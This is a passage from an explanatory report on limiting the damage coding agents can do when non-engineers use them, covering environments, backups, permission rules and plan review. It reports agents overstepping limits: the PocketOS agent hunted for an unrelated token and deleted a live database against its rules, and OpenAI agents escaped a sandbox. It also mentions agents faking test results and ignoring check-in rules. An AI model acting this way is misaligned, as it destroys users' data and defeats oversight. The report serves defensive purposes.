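Amazon is right that the permissions were a cause, because the deletion would have failed under a narrower role, but this doesn't show that the agent's part was a coincidence. If the newspaper's sources are correct, Kiro chose the deletion, and an engineer repairing a cost-tracking tool by hand might have tried something less destructive first. Amazon says the permissions were those of the engineer's role. If Kiro had also been restricted by its own role, which did not allow it to delete live environments, the engineer's excess permissions would have mattered much less.

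Peer review brings in a second person who might stop a reckless plan, but it doesn't narrow anyone's permissions. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. Amazon may also have corrected the role, since it mentions other safeguards without naming them. It seems safe to infer that non-engineers face the same problem. If an engineer at a cloud company can hold more permissions than expected, a finance director with 40 logins is unlikely to know everything they allow.

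### Official guidance and identity products

Government agencies largely agree that agents should have separate identities. The joint guidance, dated May 1, 2026, says developers should give each agent its own cryptographic keys and only the access its approved tasks require. It also advises companies to keep a registry of trusted agents, periodically compare it with the agents running, and deny access to any not listed. It recommends replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete.

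The same document advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that rules out the director's report, because supplier payments are sensitive data, and it also rules out the trade-accounting agents at Goldman Sachs. Companies clearly already use agents for more sensitive work than this advice allows. The document's recommendations on identity are easier to follow and probably more useful to a company that has already decided to use agents in its finances.

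The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the agencies behind the joint guidance, published interim advice in August after AI systems took unsanctioned actions in several incidents. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants each agent to have a unique identity, only the permissions for its assigned task, and credentials with the shortest viable lifetime. The NCSC treats every credential available to the agent as part of its "blast radius", including sessions that are already signed in. On the director's laptop, that could mean every website she has open. The NCSC also suggests using a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the target system and adds the credential to each request, so the agent never holds it.

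The NCSC wrote this advice mainly for organizations building environments for highly autonomous agents, but the part on credentials applies just as well to companies whose staff run agents on their laptops. Formal guidance will eventually replace the advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In a February concept paper, it asked for views on how to identify agents, delegate authority to them and tie their actions to a person's authorization. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The listing still describes the resulting demonstration project as planned. However, NIST (2026) has finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance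 for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens and are meant for federal agencies and cloud providers.

Vendors are already selling parts of such a system. NIST says many are building agent registries, credentials, delegation and policy management. Microsoft describes an identity layer, based on open standards, for authenticating, authorizing and managing AI, and Okta promotes policy checks enforced in real time. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes the chipmaker's platform for controlling agents' identity, authority and access while they run, with optional hardware monitoring.

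These are descriptions of features, and whether a particular system denies an out-of-scope request depends heavily on how the company has configured it. The company can check by running a harmless trial on a test copy of its systems. In the trial, staff give the agent the director's two-system task, tell it to open payroll as well, and check that the payroll system denies access. They then cancel the task halfway through and try the old credentials to see whether they still work.

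## Which systems an agent may reach, and how damage is undone

Narrow access rights limit what an agent can do inside a system. A company can also choose which copy of the system the agent works on, since a command that would wreck the live customer database does no lasting harm to a disposable copy. Engineers keep several versions of their software and data, called environments, for this reason. Most non-engineers have used only the live one, so they may not know there is a choice.

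### Five environments for an agent's work

The support manager still wants reminders turned back on for the 300 customers who complained. Her agent could make the change in production within a minute. The company could instead have it make the change in four safer environments first, and ask for evidence before it moves from one environment to the next.

| Environment | What a non-engineer's agent may do | Evidence needed to move up |
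|---|---|---|
| Sample data | Anything, including deleting it all, because every record is invented | The result matches an answer the employee worked out by hand |
| Isolated copy | Change and delete records in a snapshot of the real data, with names and contact details masked | The number of changed records is what the employee expected, and a second run changes nothing more |
| Read-only view of live data | Search current records and list the changes it would make | The system's owner agrees to the exact list |
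| Test system | Change settings in a full working version of the product that has no customers | Connected systems such as email and billing behave normally, and someone has successfully undone the change |
| Production | Make the approved change and no other | For repeat runs without fresh approval, a history of runs that needed no correction |

The manager first tests the agent's script on ten invented customers, and it turns on reminders for the right ones. On the isolated copy, it changes 340 records instead of 300, because she had listed the complaints by company name and some companies have several accounts. She can tell from the count that something is wrong, even though she can't read the script.

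The copy is a week old, so the agent next checks its corrected list against live data. Nine customers have since turned on reminders themselves and four have closed their accounts, which leaves 287. When the agent makes the change on the test system, the software immediately tries to send every reminder those customers missed while reminders were off. The test system's mail program delivers nothing outside the company, so no customer receives them. In production, some customers would have received six emails at once.

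The table orders the environments by how much the agent could damage, but the order would be different for confidentiality. Reading live data damages nothing, yet real names and balances enter the agent's session and may pass to the AI company that runs the model. An employee who isn't allowed to see customer data can use a test system filled with invented records but shouldn't have the read-only view. That view also has to use a database account without write permission, because telling the agent not to change anything doesn't prevent it from doing so.

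Most jobs that a non-engineer gives an agent, such as a report or a chart, need only the read-only view. When a job needs to change production, the agent can hand the tested script to an automated system that runs only approved scripts, so the agent never holds a credential that can change live records. This might take the manager a day instead of a minute, which is a reasonable delay for a change to 287 accounts. The ordinary support screen is a better way to correct a single customer's setting.

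### What keeps the environments apart

Isolation keeps the agent away from files and programs it doesn't need. The agent runs on a separate machine or in a sandbox with only the files for its task, so it can't search the manager's downloads folder or the passwords saved in her browser. Network limits control which addresses the agent can contact. While it works on the isolated copy, it might be allowed to reach only that copy and a site that supplies software components. With separate credentials, each environment accepts only its own keys, so the key to the test database doesn't open the live one.

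A company needs more than one of these barriers because any of them can fail. According to Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that agents in an internal evaluation had broken out of their sandbox, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents ran on two of OpenAI's most capable models at the time. An agent fixing a reminder setting is much less likely to attempt anything similar, but a company still shouldn't rely on a sandbox alone.

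Network limits can't always keep an agent away from live systems, because hosting companies often let customers manage their test and live systems through the same web address. An agent that needs this address for test work can also send it commands that affect live systems, and then only the agent's credential determines whether they succeed.

A single stray credential can defeat the limits on an agent's access. If an engineer left a key in a file on a manager's laptop, the manager's agent could find and use it, even in a session meant to involve only test data. Security staff can scan a laptop for saved keys before they allow an agent on it. They should replace any live key they find as well as delete the file, since other copies may exist.

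Least privilege applies to access tokens too. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the access options at Railway, the hosting company where he works. An account token opens everything the user can reach, across every team. A workspace token covers one team, and a project token covers one project or a single environment within it. Outside apps can also connect through OAuth. Administrators can mark an environment as restricted, which hides its settings and logs from other staff but still lets them send new code to it. An agent with a project token for only the test environment can't touch production. In April 2026, however, an agent working in one Railway customer's test environment found an account token, which isn't limited to one environment.

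### How PocketOS lost its live database

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mainly car-rental companies, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The incident happened on Friday, April 24, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, and the company's founder, Crane, described it the next day. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane writes that the company was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its test environment.

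The agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a block of storage on Railway's servers. It had no token for this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single command, which deleted the volume and the production database on it in nine seconds.

Crane doesn't say who gave the agent its task. It may have been him, since he created the token and questioned the agent afterward. Whoever it was worked at a software company and was doing ordinary engineering work, so this case is about technical staff. Applying it to non-engineers is an inference, as it was with the AWS disruption, but even Crane, who knew what a token was, didn't know that this one could delete his database.

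Crane and Abdelwahab both say the agent deleted the startup's database with a Railway token, and both print the command, which went to Railway's own address. They had opposing interests, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was defending its product, so their agreement settles which credential was used. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes instead that the agent found and used an AWS key, then went looking for the backups. Crane and Abdelwahab describe a single command and no separate search for backups.

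Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and he says every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it gave full control. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but that this one had account-wide access and Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Both are probably right in part. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited to certain projects, and he doesn't mention one that allows changes to domains but not deletions. If Crane needed to manage domains for the live product, even a token limited to production might have been able to delete the database. It would have been safer to keep the token off any machine where an agent worked.

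When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had guessed only the test environment would be affected and hadn't checked. This "confession", which newspapers emphasized, is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The more useful detail is that the agent deleted the volume despite written rules against destructive actions from both Cursor and PocketOS.

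According to Crane, Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume itself, so the same command deleted them too. The newest backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

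Railway did recover the rest. Abdelwahab reports that the customer is running again with all its data, and *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) dates the recovery to two days after the deletion. Some later accounts missed this, including *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the data-security company Cyera, which still describes some of the data as permanently lost. Railway is the better source here because it carried out the recovery, while Crane wrote his post before it happened.

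Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used. He says that the company keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable on screen. Either way, a usable copy existed all weekend, but PocketOS didn't know about it and had no way to restore it.

Railway already had a safeguard that would have prevented most of this. Anyone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion command sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by programs and to backups. Other companies should look for the same gap in their systems. Non-engineers are used to confirmation boxes and recycle bins, but these are often part of the screens people use, which an agent may bypass.

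### A television season that an agent may not have deleted

In October 2026, news sites around the world reported that an AI agent had deleted a season of Swedish reality television. According to the original report in the newspaper Aftonbladet, as summarized in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), the production company had given an agent access to the server that held the finished season of *The Challenge*, and the agent deleted the project beyond recovery, along with many hundreds of days of work. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) identifies the production company as Mastiff and notes that Aftonbladet relied on unnamed sources.

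The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed from the start that a "technical breakdown" had forced it to postpone the show, but its press officer knew nothing about an AI agent. According to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), TV4 then investigated and concluded that human error caused the deletion and that no AI was involved. Program director Mia Lindqvist also blamed a failed backup.

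The agent's supposed user remains unknown. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* spread the story widely, but it relied on Aftonbladet's sources and named no user. The article suggests that the agent may have been managing files, but this is a guess based on the permissions the agent would have needed. If someone gave the agent access, that person could have been an editor, a producer or an engineer.

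This is too little evidence to count the case as an agent incident, let alone one involving a non-engineer. Unnamed sources told one newspaper that an agent was responsible, but the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and denied it on the record. The denial isn't conclusive, since Mastiff ran the production and the reports don't explain how TV4 investigated, but it is better evidence than the original claim.

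Nobody disputes that the finished edit was lost and that the backup didn't work. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, but TV4 had to move the premiere from November 22 to 2027. With a working backup, TV4 would have kept the November date whether a person or an agent deleted the files.

### Cyera's 188 cases

Halamish and Tokarev tried to collect every public case of this kind. They gathered 7,246 reports from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and online discussions of software failures. They used the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 to clean, filter and group the reports, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of them, an AI system harmed an organization without an outside attacker.

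Their categories add up to more than 188:

| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Weak access controls, bypassed safeguards and agents that gained extra privileges | 59 |
| Exposed data and credentials | 22 |
| Deleted data and code | 65 |
| Disrupted services and physical systems | 30 |
| Silent errors, such as invented records or faked test results | 23 |
| Financial losses | 19 |
| Total | 218 |

Some cases may belong to two categories, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. They also define the 188 as the cases that involved production environments. The two definitions don't match, because an agent can harm a company without touching production, for example by running up a large bill during a test.

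The cases also vary in quality. Several are complaints that single users posted on GitHub. One user reported that Claude Code had deleted much of a Windows drive during a session left unattended for about 40 minutes. Three runaway loops each supposedly cost $47,000, so it's fairly likely that one story circulated in several versions. The collection also includes stalled robotaxis and a customer-service chatbot, which aren't coding agents. It counts the AWS Cost Explorer disruption as agent damage, which Amazon disputes.

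Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells data security tools, and two months after the study it published a series of posts about harmful agents to accompany the launch of Agent Guardian, a product aimed at the problem. The study recommends controls that check an agent's actions as they happen, which is what a company in this market wants to sell. The advice may still be right, and the PocketOS case supports it, but Cyera has a reason to prefer a large total and a frightening trend.

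Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they connect to the spread of coding agents in businesses. If companies used agents ten times as much, they would have ten times as many accidents with no change in the risk per session. Journalists also became more interested in such stories, which alone would produce more reports.

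Nobody can calculate an incident rate from this collection, because nobody has a matching count of uses. The 188 cases would amount to about two per million agent sessions if they came from 100 million sessions, or about two per 100 million if they came from 10 billion. The number of incidents is also uncertain. Halamish and Tokarev believe that companies keep many of them quiet, especially leaks and excessive permissions that caused no visible damage, and they are surely right.

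Surveys of companies don't fill the gap. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey by the analyst firm EMA. A company that saw one out-of-scope action in a million sessions counts toward the 65% just as much as one that saw ten in a hundred. The most useful rate for access policy would be the number of harmful actions per thousand sessions in which a non-engineer's agent could change live data. A company could measure this in its own systems if it records sessions and near misses.

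The collection is more useful as a list of things that go wrong. Deletion is the largest category, and coding agents working without a confirmation step caused most of the deletions. Deletions may be overrepresented because they are dramatic and easy to notice, but a company could still reasonably start by making sure it can reverse one.

### Controls that reverse or contain damage

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete it. It should be kept in a separate account, under a credential that no agent or ordinary employee holds, and the storage service should block its deletion until a set date. The backup's age determines how much work the company loses. If a car-rental firm takes 40 bookings a day, it would have to reconstruct at most 40 after restoring a nightly backup, but about 3,600 if the backup were three months old.

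Companies also have to keep backups long enough to undo errors that nobody notices right away. Suppose an agent enters wrong tax codes in supplier records, and an accountant discovers them after 45 days. If the company keeps backups for only 30 days, every copy it still has contains the wrong codes.

Delayed deletion hides a deleted item and erases it only after a waiting period. Restoring the item is quicker than using a backup because the data never leaves the system. The agent's credential must not be able to shorten the wait or erase hidden items early. The right waiting period depends on how soon someone will notice the deletion. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been plenty. But with a 48-hour wait, an item deleted on Friday afternoon is erased on Sunday afternoon, before an office that closes for the weekend would notice. A week would suit most internal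 tools better, provided the company can still meet legal deadlines for erasing personal data.

A staged release limits how many people a mistake can affect. The support manager's change could go to five customers on Monday, 50 on Tuesday and the remaining 232 on Thursday, with someone checking for complaints in between. This works for changes that a company can divide up, including most new product features and most bulk edits to records.

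In a rollback, engineers restore the previous version of the software. This is usually quick, but it leaves data unchanged. Suppose the company had released the reversed reminder switch without converting the old records. A rollback after three days would correct the switch for everyone who hadn't touched it. But customers who had changed the setting in that time would have saved their choice under the new meaning, so the restored code would read it backward.

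A script that edits data in bulk should save each record's old value before changing it. An undo script can then restore the 287 customers' settings one by one, skipping any that a customer has changed since. Non-engineers can ask an agent for these safeguards in a sentence and easily test them on the isolated copy.

Stopping the agent helps when damage accumulates over time. Halamish and Tokarev cite a coding agent that kept retrying a failed step and spent $4,200 in three hours because nothing was in place to stop it. At that rate, a $200 spending limit would have ended the session in under nine minutes. Another program made 2.3 million requests over a weekend, or about 13 a second. Automatic limits on spending and on the number of changes are more dependable than a stop button, because the user may be away. There should also be a stop button, and it has to end any work the agent has started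 on other machines, since closing the laptop may not.

The table applies these controls to PocketOS, the television season and the invented reminder switch, as if the company had released the switch with the fault still in it.

| Control | PocketOS | *The Challenge* | Reminder switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent backup in a separate account | Restored the same day, with at most a day's bookings missing | Finished edit restored | Little help, since the old records are intact |
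| Delayed deletion | Undone within minutes | Undone, if someone noticed in time | No help, since nothing was deleted |
| Staged release | No help, since the deletion wasn't part of a release | No help | Wrong reminders reach only a few customers |
| Rollback | No help, since the code was intact | No help | Fixes most accounts but can't recall emails |
| Stopping the agent | Too slow for a nine-second deletion | No help, if no agent was involved | No help, since the agent had finished |

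No single control works in all three columns, so a company has to match its controls to the work its agents do. Staged releases and rollback are the most useful if non-engineers' agents can change only code, but separate backups and delayed deletion matter more if the agents can reach stored data or files.

The television season had a backup, but it failed when the producers needed it. A company can only find out whether a backup works by restoring it. If the company gives non-engineers' agents an isolated copy of its data, it can test its backups with almost no extra work by building that copy each week from the latest one. If the backup is broken, the support manager will find the copy empty and report it, and engineers can repair the backup before anyone needs it.

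## Permission prompts and centrally managed settings

Stopping a bad command before it runs is much easier than restoring a backup afterward. A permission prompt helps the user do this only if she can tell that the command is bad. The support manager can't, so her approval is weak evidence that the command is safe. Adding more prompts won't fix this, but a company can set rules for which commands trigger one.

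### How an agent comes to act, ask or stop

The AI model in a coding agent only proposes actions. The program around it, such as Claude Code or Codex, compares each proposal with a set of rules and then runs it, asks the user for approval, or refuses it. According to Liatrio's *1.8 permissions and security*, a training course that quotes Claude Code's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches.

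Suppose a company has an internal program for reports. Its administrators allow every command that starts with "report", require a prompt for "report publish" and deny "report delete". When the agent tries "report delete march", the command matches both the allow rule and the deny rule, and Claude Code blocks it because it checks deny rules first. Claude Code prompts for permission before running "report publish march" and runs "report view march" without a prompt. If it checked allow rules first, all three commands would run without a prompt.

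When no rule matches, the outcome depends on the product and its mode. By default, Claude Code reads files freely but asks before it edits one or runs most commands. Codex usually works inside its sandbox without asking but asks before it goes beyond the working folder or uses the network. A Codex user may therefore see fewer prompts for the same job.

These rules mostly match the text of a command, which makes them easy to get wrong. In its course, Liatrio warns that Claude may write the same command in several forms, so a user can get a prompt for something she thought she had allowed, and advises administrators to understand every form of a command before allowing it. Deny rules can let through actions they were meant to block. The rule against "report delete", for example, doesn't stop a different command that erases the report's file directly. A credential that can't delete reports would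 stop both commands.

Claude Code and Codex can also approve actions automatically. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026), a review of controls on engineering agents, lists a mode in which a classifier makes some of Claude Code's permission decisions, and an "auto-review" feature in Codex. Users can also turn prompts off. OWASP warns that an agent with automatic acceptance and a developer's full permissions can install software, write to any file and push changes to a repository. An attacker who gained control of the agent could do as much damage as one who had broken into the developer's computer.

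For a non-engineer, an automatic reviewer is probably better than permission prompts she can't understand, because the reviewer at least examines the command. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, objects that one unpredictable component can't be a trustworthy control on another. That is a good reason not to rely on an automatic reviewer to protect the customer database, but a weaker reason not to use one for actions that the company's fixed rules leave open.

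### Company, project and user settings

Permission rules can come from several places. Anthropic's *Settings reference* lists four settings files for Claude Code. The table gives their order of precedence.

| Rank | File | Who controls it | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Managed | The company's administrators | Every session the company manages |
| 2 | Local | One user, partly through answers to prompts | That user's copy of one project |
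| 3 | Project | The team that owns the project | Everyone working on the project |
| 4 | User | One user | All of that user's projects |

If two files give different values for an ordinary setting, such as the AI model, the higher-ranked file wins. But Claude Code combines the permission rules from all the files before checking them. If the managed settings deny a command, no other file can allow it. If they require a prompt before publishing, the manager can't remove the prompt by allowing publication in her own file, because ask rules take precedence over allow rules.

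A user's own allow rules still apply to anything the managed settings leave out. An administrator who denies "report delete" but forgets "invoice delete" leaves that decision to the user, who may allow it permanently after the third prompt. Managed settings therefore need to cover every kind of action the company cares about, and they should also disable the mode that skips prompts. Codex administrators can likewise prevent users from turning off approvals or the sandbox.

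Licensing is a simpler central control. According to Anthropic's *Deployment, Configuration, and Adoption Playbook*, an employee with a chat-only seat can't use Claude Code. The guide also suggests starting a rollout with 50 to 100 people and watching them for two to four weeks. Administrators could use such a pilot to find which harmless commands produce the most prompts and allow those centrally, so that employees don't each have to build their own list of permissions prompt by prompt.

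Few teams seem to put permission limits in the files they share. Madatha examined 6,145 agent configuration files from 10,008 public GitHub repositories and found that fewer than 1% declared any. Among files that configure GitHub's own automation, the figure was 33%. Madatha calls the comparison indicative only, because the program that searched for limits was fragile and found just 31 genuine examples. Public repositories also wouldn't normally contain a company's managed settings, so the finding applies more to public projects than to companies' internal rules.

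### Written instructions and enforced limits

Most of the files Madatha studied contain instructions in ordinary language, such as "never edit the billing folder". The AI model reads the instruction along with the user's request and usually follows it. An enforced limit is a check by software outside the model. If the agent proposes an edit to the billing folder, the software blocks it, regardless of how the model interpreted the instruction.

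A short policy for the support manager's agent would need both:

- The agent may read and edit the project's files and run its tests without asking.
- It must ask before it submits a change to colleagues or publishes a page.
- It may not open live customer data, read saved passwords or install software.
- If a rule blocks it, it must stop and tell the user, who can ask the billing team for help.

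Allow rules and a sandbox can enforce the first line, and a managed ask rule can enforce the second. For the third, the company should add deny rules, keep live credentials off the manager's laptop and run the agent under an account that can't install software. The last line is only an instruction, because a rule that blocks one action can't stop the agent from looking for another route to the same goal. The PocketOS agent kept looking until it found a token, despite its written rules.

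In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) found the same gap in a small experiment under less dramatic conditions. They gave Claude Code written rules from an imaginary cautious developer and had it complete two programming tasks involving 11 edits. An AI judge decided that four of the edits required the agent to check with the developer first. Claude Code checked in for two and made the other two without asking, although its instructions explicitly covered that kind of change.

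Hedwig, the researchers' own agent, uses a separate program to decide when to check in with the developer. The program learns from the developer's past approvals and refusals. Hedwig asked about all four edits that required a check-in and about two that didn't. For an imaginary permissive developer, who required no check-ins, Hedwig asked four times and Claude Code never asked. Four required check-ins are far too few to estimate how often agents ignore instructions, and the researchers were testing their own product against a rival. Still, the result shows that an agent can fail to follow a clear written rule on a routine task, even when nobody is trying to trick it.

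Another weakness of instruction files, according to OWASP, is that an outsider can change them through a malicious pull request and the agent can edit them itself. Administrators should keep managed settings where neither the agent nor its user can change them.

Even so, instructions can cover requirements that permission rules can't, such as "keep every customer's existing choice about reminders". A command that breaks this requirement looks just like one that respects it, so the manager has to state the requirement in her request, and someone has to test for it.

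### Prompts the user cannot read

A permission prompt can still help someone who doesn't understand the command. It makes her pause, and she may notice that the agent is doing something unrelated to her request. If she asked for a new label and the prompt mentions payroll, she can say no without knowing how to program. But the commands for emptying a test database and the live one may differ by a single word in a long address, and she has no way to tell which one she is looking at.

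Frequent prompts make the problem worse. A typical Claude Code session in Anthropic's study had about 40 actions. If a quarter of them triggered a prompt, someone who ran 20 sessions a month would answer 200 prompts. If one of those 200 were dangerous, the user would probably have correctly approved a hundred or more harmless commands before seeing it. People in this situation tend to stop reading the prompts, which security specialists call approval fatigue.

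Even engineers can approve commands with little review. In February 2026, a developer described on the ironPeak site how he glanced at each command "for half a second" and pressed allow. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, interviewed ten software practitioners, one of whom said that repeated confirmations had taught them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Non-engineers have less reason to try reading the commands because they are less likely to understand them.

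It is harder to say how often people approve things they should refuse. Felder and colleagues cite a system called HULA, which requires engineers to approve a plan before the agent writes any code. In regular use, engineers approved 82% of the plans it successfully generated. People may well approve single commands more often, since a command is shorter and interrupts them in the middle of a job. The high approval rate also doesn't prove that the engineers were careless, because the plans they approved may all have been good.

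A company could learn more by running an exercise on a test copy, in which five of 50 permission prompts are for actions clearly outside the task, and counting how many of the five each person refuses. If someone refuses none, the company should restrict that person's agent as tightly as one that runs without prompts.

There is also little evidence on how supervision differs between novices and experts. Felder and colleagues summarize earlier research in which experienced developers kept control by delegating in detail and supervising at important moments, while novices alternated between relying on the agent too much and avoiding it. Those novices were learning to program, so applying the findings to an accountant is an inference, though it fits the patchy checking that Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe found among non-developers.

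Shukla and colleagues surveyed only experts, and 20 of the 21 respondents had programmed for at least eight years. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two more wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. They also cite a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred some checks along the way to a single confirmation at the end. These preferences don't show which arrangement catches the most mistakes. A non-engineer might reasonably want more interruptions than an expert but be less able to use them.

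One remedy is to have the agent explain each command in plain words, but the explanation comes from the same model that chose the command. If the model has confused the live database with the test one, its explanation will probably contain the same error. Felder and colleagues also cite research showing that explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it is correct.

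A better prompt would contain facts that other software has checked, such as "This will change 340 customer records in the live database, and you can undo it until Friday." A count like that alerted the support manager to the faulty script on the isolated copy. The company's engineers would have to build these checks for each important system, so they make most sense for the few commands that non-engineers' agents use often.

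Prompts about technical matters could go to an engineer instead. If 100 employees each sent two prompts a day and each prompt took two minutes to answer, the engineer would spend almost seven hours a day on them and would soon suffer from the same fatigue. The company can reduce the load by setting central rules that deny risky commands and allow safe ones, so that the engineer sees only the unusual cases.

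### Approving a plan

Claude Code and Codex both have a plan mode, in which the agent studies the code and describes what it intends to do before changing anything. The user can then approve one document instead of dozens of commands. This is a big improvement for non-engineers, because a plan can describe what the changes will do. A step like "Reverse the meaning of the stored reminder setting" is still obscure, but the support manager can ask about it.

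Felder and colleagues' interviews suggest that many people don't read plans carefully either. Six of the ten practitioners described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or skipping them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect the result later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line, a check that non-engineers can't do.

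The researchers then built Waypoint, a system that divides a plan into parts a user can edit and comment on. It shows the agent's assumptions and lets the user add acceptance criteria, conditions the finished work must meet. When the user sends comments, the agent revises the plan, and this can repeat until she authorizes the work.

Sixteen developers each used both Waypoint and an ordinary plan mode in Claude Code or Codex, in an order that varied between participants. With Waypoint, more of their comments and edits were about what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer were about how the plan looked. They also reported greater control and were more willing to accept the agent's planned work, but they took longer.

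The shift toward behavior and verification is the most encouraging part for non-engineers, since the support manager knows how reminders should behave. She could add the criterion "every existing customer's setting stays as it is now", which would have exposed the fault in the reversed switch if the agent had tested for it. The greater readiness to accept is harder to interpret. It is good if the plans were sound, but Felder and colleagues cite research in which plausible plans increased misplaced trust. All 16 participants were developers, so the study doesn't show whether an accountant would ask useful questions about a plan or simply feel more in control.

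A plan can also be wrong in ways that neither its reader nor the agent can see. One practitioner described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction recorded deep in another team's internal wiki. The agent also may not follow the plan. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 attempts at programming tasks in which agents frequently departed from the plans they had received. The company must therefore still enforce its limits after the user approves a plan. For example, if the approved plan mentions only the account page, the software should refuse changes to the payment system.

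### Passwords in saved approvals

Many prompts let users opt out of later ones. When a user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code writes an allow rule to the local settings file in the project folder. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* that the rule is the approved command, verbatim. If the agent puts a database password in the command, the file then contains that password in readable text.

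The user may never open this file, but it is stored with the project's other files. If she or the agent saves the whole folder to a repository, the password is saved too. Anyone who can see the repository can then read the password, including anyone on the internet if the repository is public.

In November 2026, the security company Apiiro examined 104,185 public copies of the local settings file on GitHub and found that 1,122 of them, or about 1.1%, held at least one secret, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). Those files held 1,379 secrets. Apiiro also looked at old versions of repositories, shared settings files and saved conversations with agents, which brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026).

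InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets in the local files and another 1,160 elsewhere, which add up to 2,282 rather than 2,539. IT Post's figure of 1,379 plus the 1,160 equals exactly 2,539, so 1,122 is almost certainly the number of files.

Larger files were much more likely to contain a secret. Cornelißen reports that one in ten files over 8 kilobytes had one, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. Users who keep adding permanent approvals without reading them would produce this pattern, but careful users could too, because a longer list has more chances to include a password.

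Apiiro did not try any of the credentials, so nobody knows how many still worked. Some may have been out of date or opened only test systems. The public files also don't show whether an engineer or a non-engineer gave the approval. Because the study covered public repositories, it can't give a rate for private ones, where companies keep most of their code. Fewer people can see a password leaked in a private repository, but another employee's agent could still find and use it, much as the PocketOS agent did with its token.

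An earlier study did report working credentials. *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*, by Lakera, another security company, describes the same fault in npm packages, which are software that programmers publish for others to use. Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages and found the settings file in 428 of them. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), 33 of those files, about one in 13, contained live credentials. TechTalks adds that ordinary tools for finding secrets often miss these credentials because they are inside approved commands, in a file the tools weren't designed to check.

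Switching to a newer AI model doesn't help. Apiiro reproduced the behavior with recent Claude models, and Cornelißen says the cause is how Claude Code stores approvals. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, only Claude Code saved the full command this way by default. IT Post reports that Anthropic's head of Claude Code said on a programmers' forum that the company was considering a way to remove secrets from saved approvals.

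Administrators can already keep the local settings file out of every repository and have the agent's tools fetch passwords from a protected store, so that passwords never appear in a command. If a password has already reached a repository, someone has to replace it, because deleting the file leaves the old version in the project's history. The support manager shouldn't have to decide whether to permanently approve a command she can't read, so administrators can also put common safe commands in the managed settings, which makes most permanent approvals unnecessary.

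## Reviewing code changes made by non-engineers

Permission rules limit what an agent can do during a session, and code review afterward checks what it wrote. Review matters more for a non-engineer's change than for an engineer's, because the person who requested the code can't read it and the reviewer may be the first human to read it.

### From pull request to release

Suppose the support manager wants to let customers download their invoices as a spreadsheet. Her agent adds a button to the account page. She tries it in a preview with a made-up customer, the file looks right, and the agent opens a pull request.

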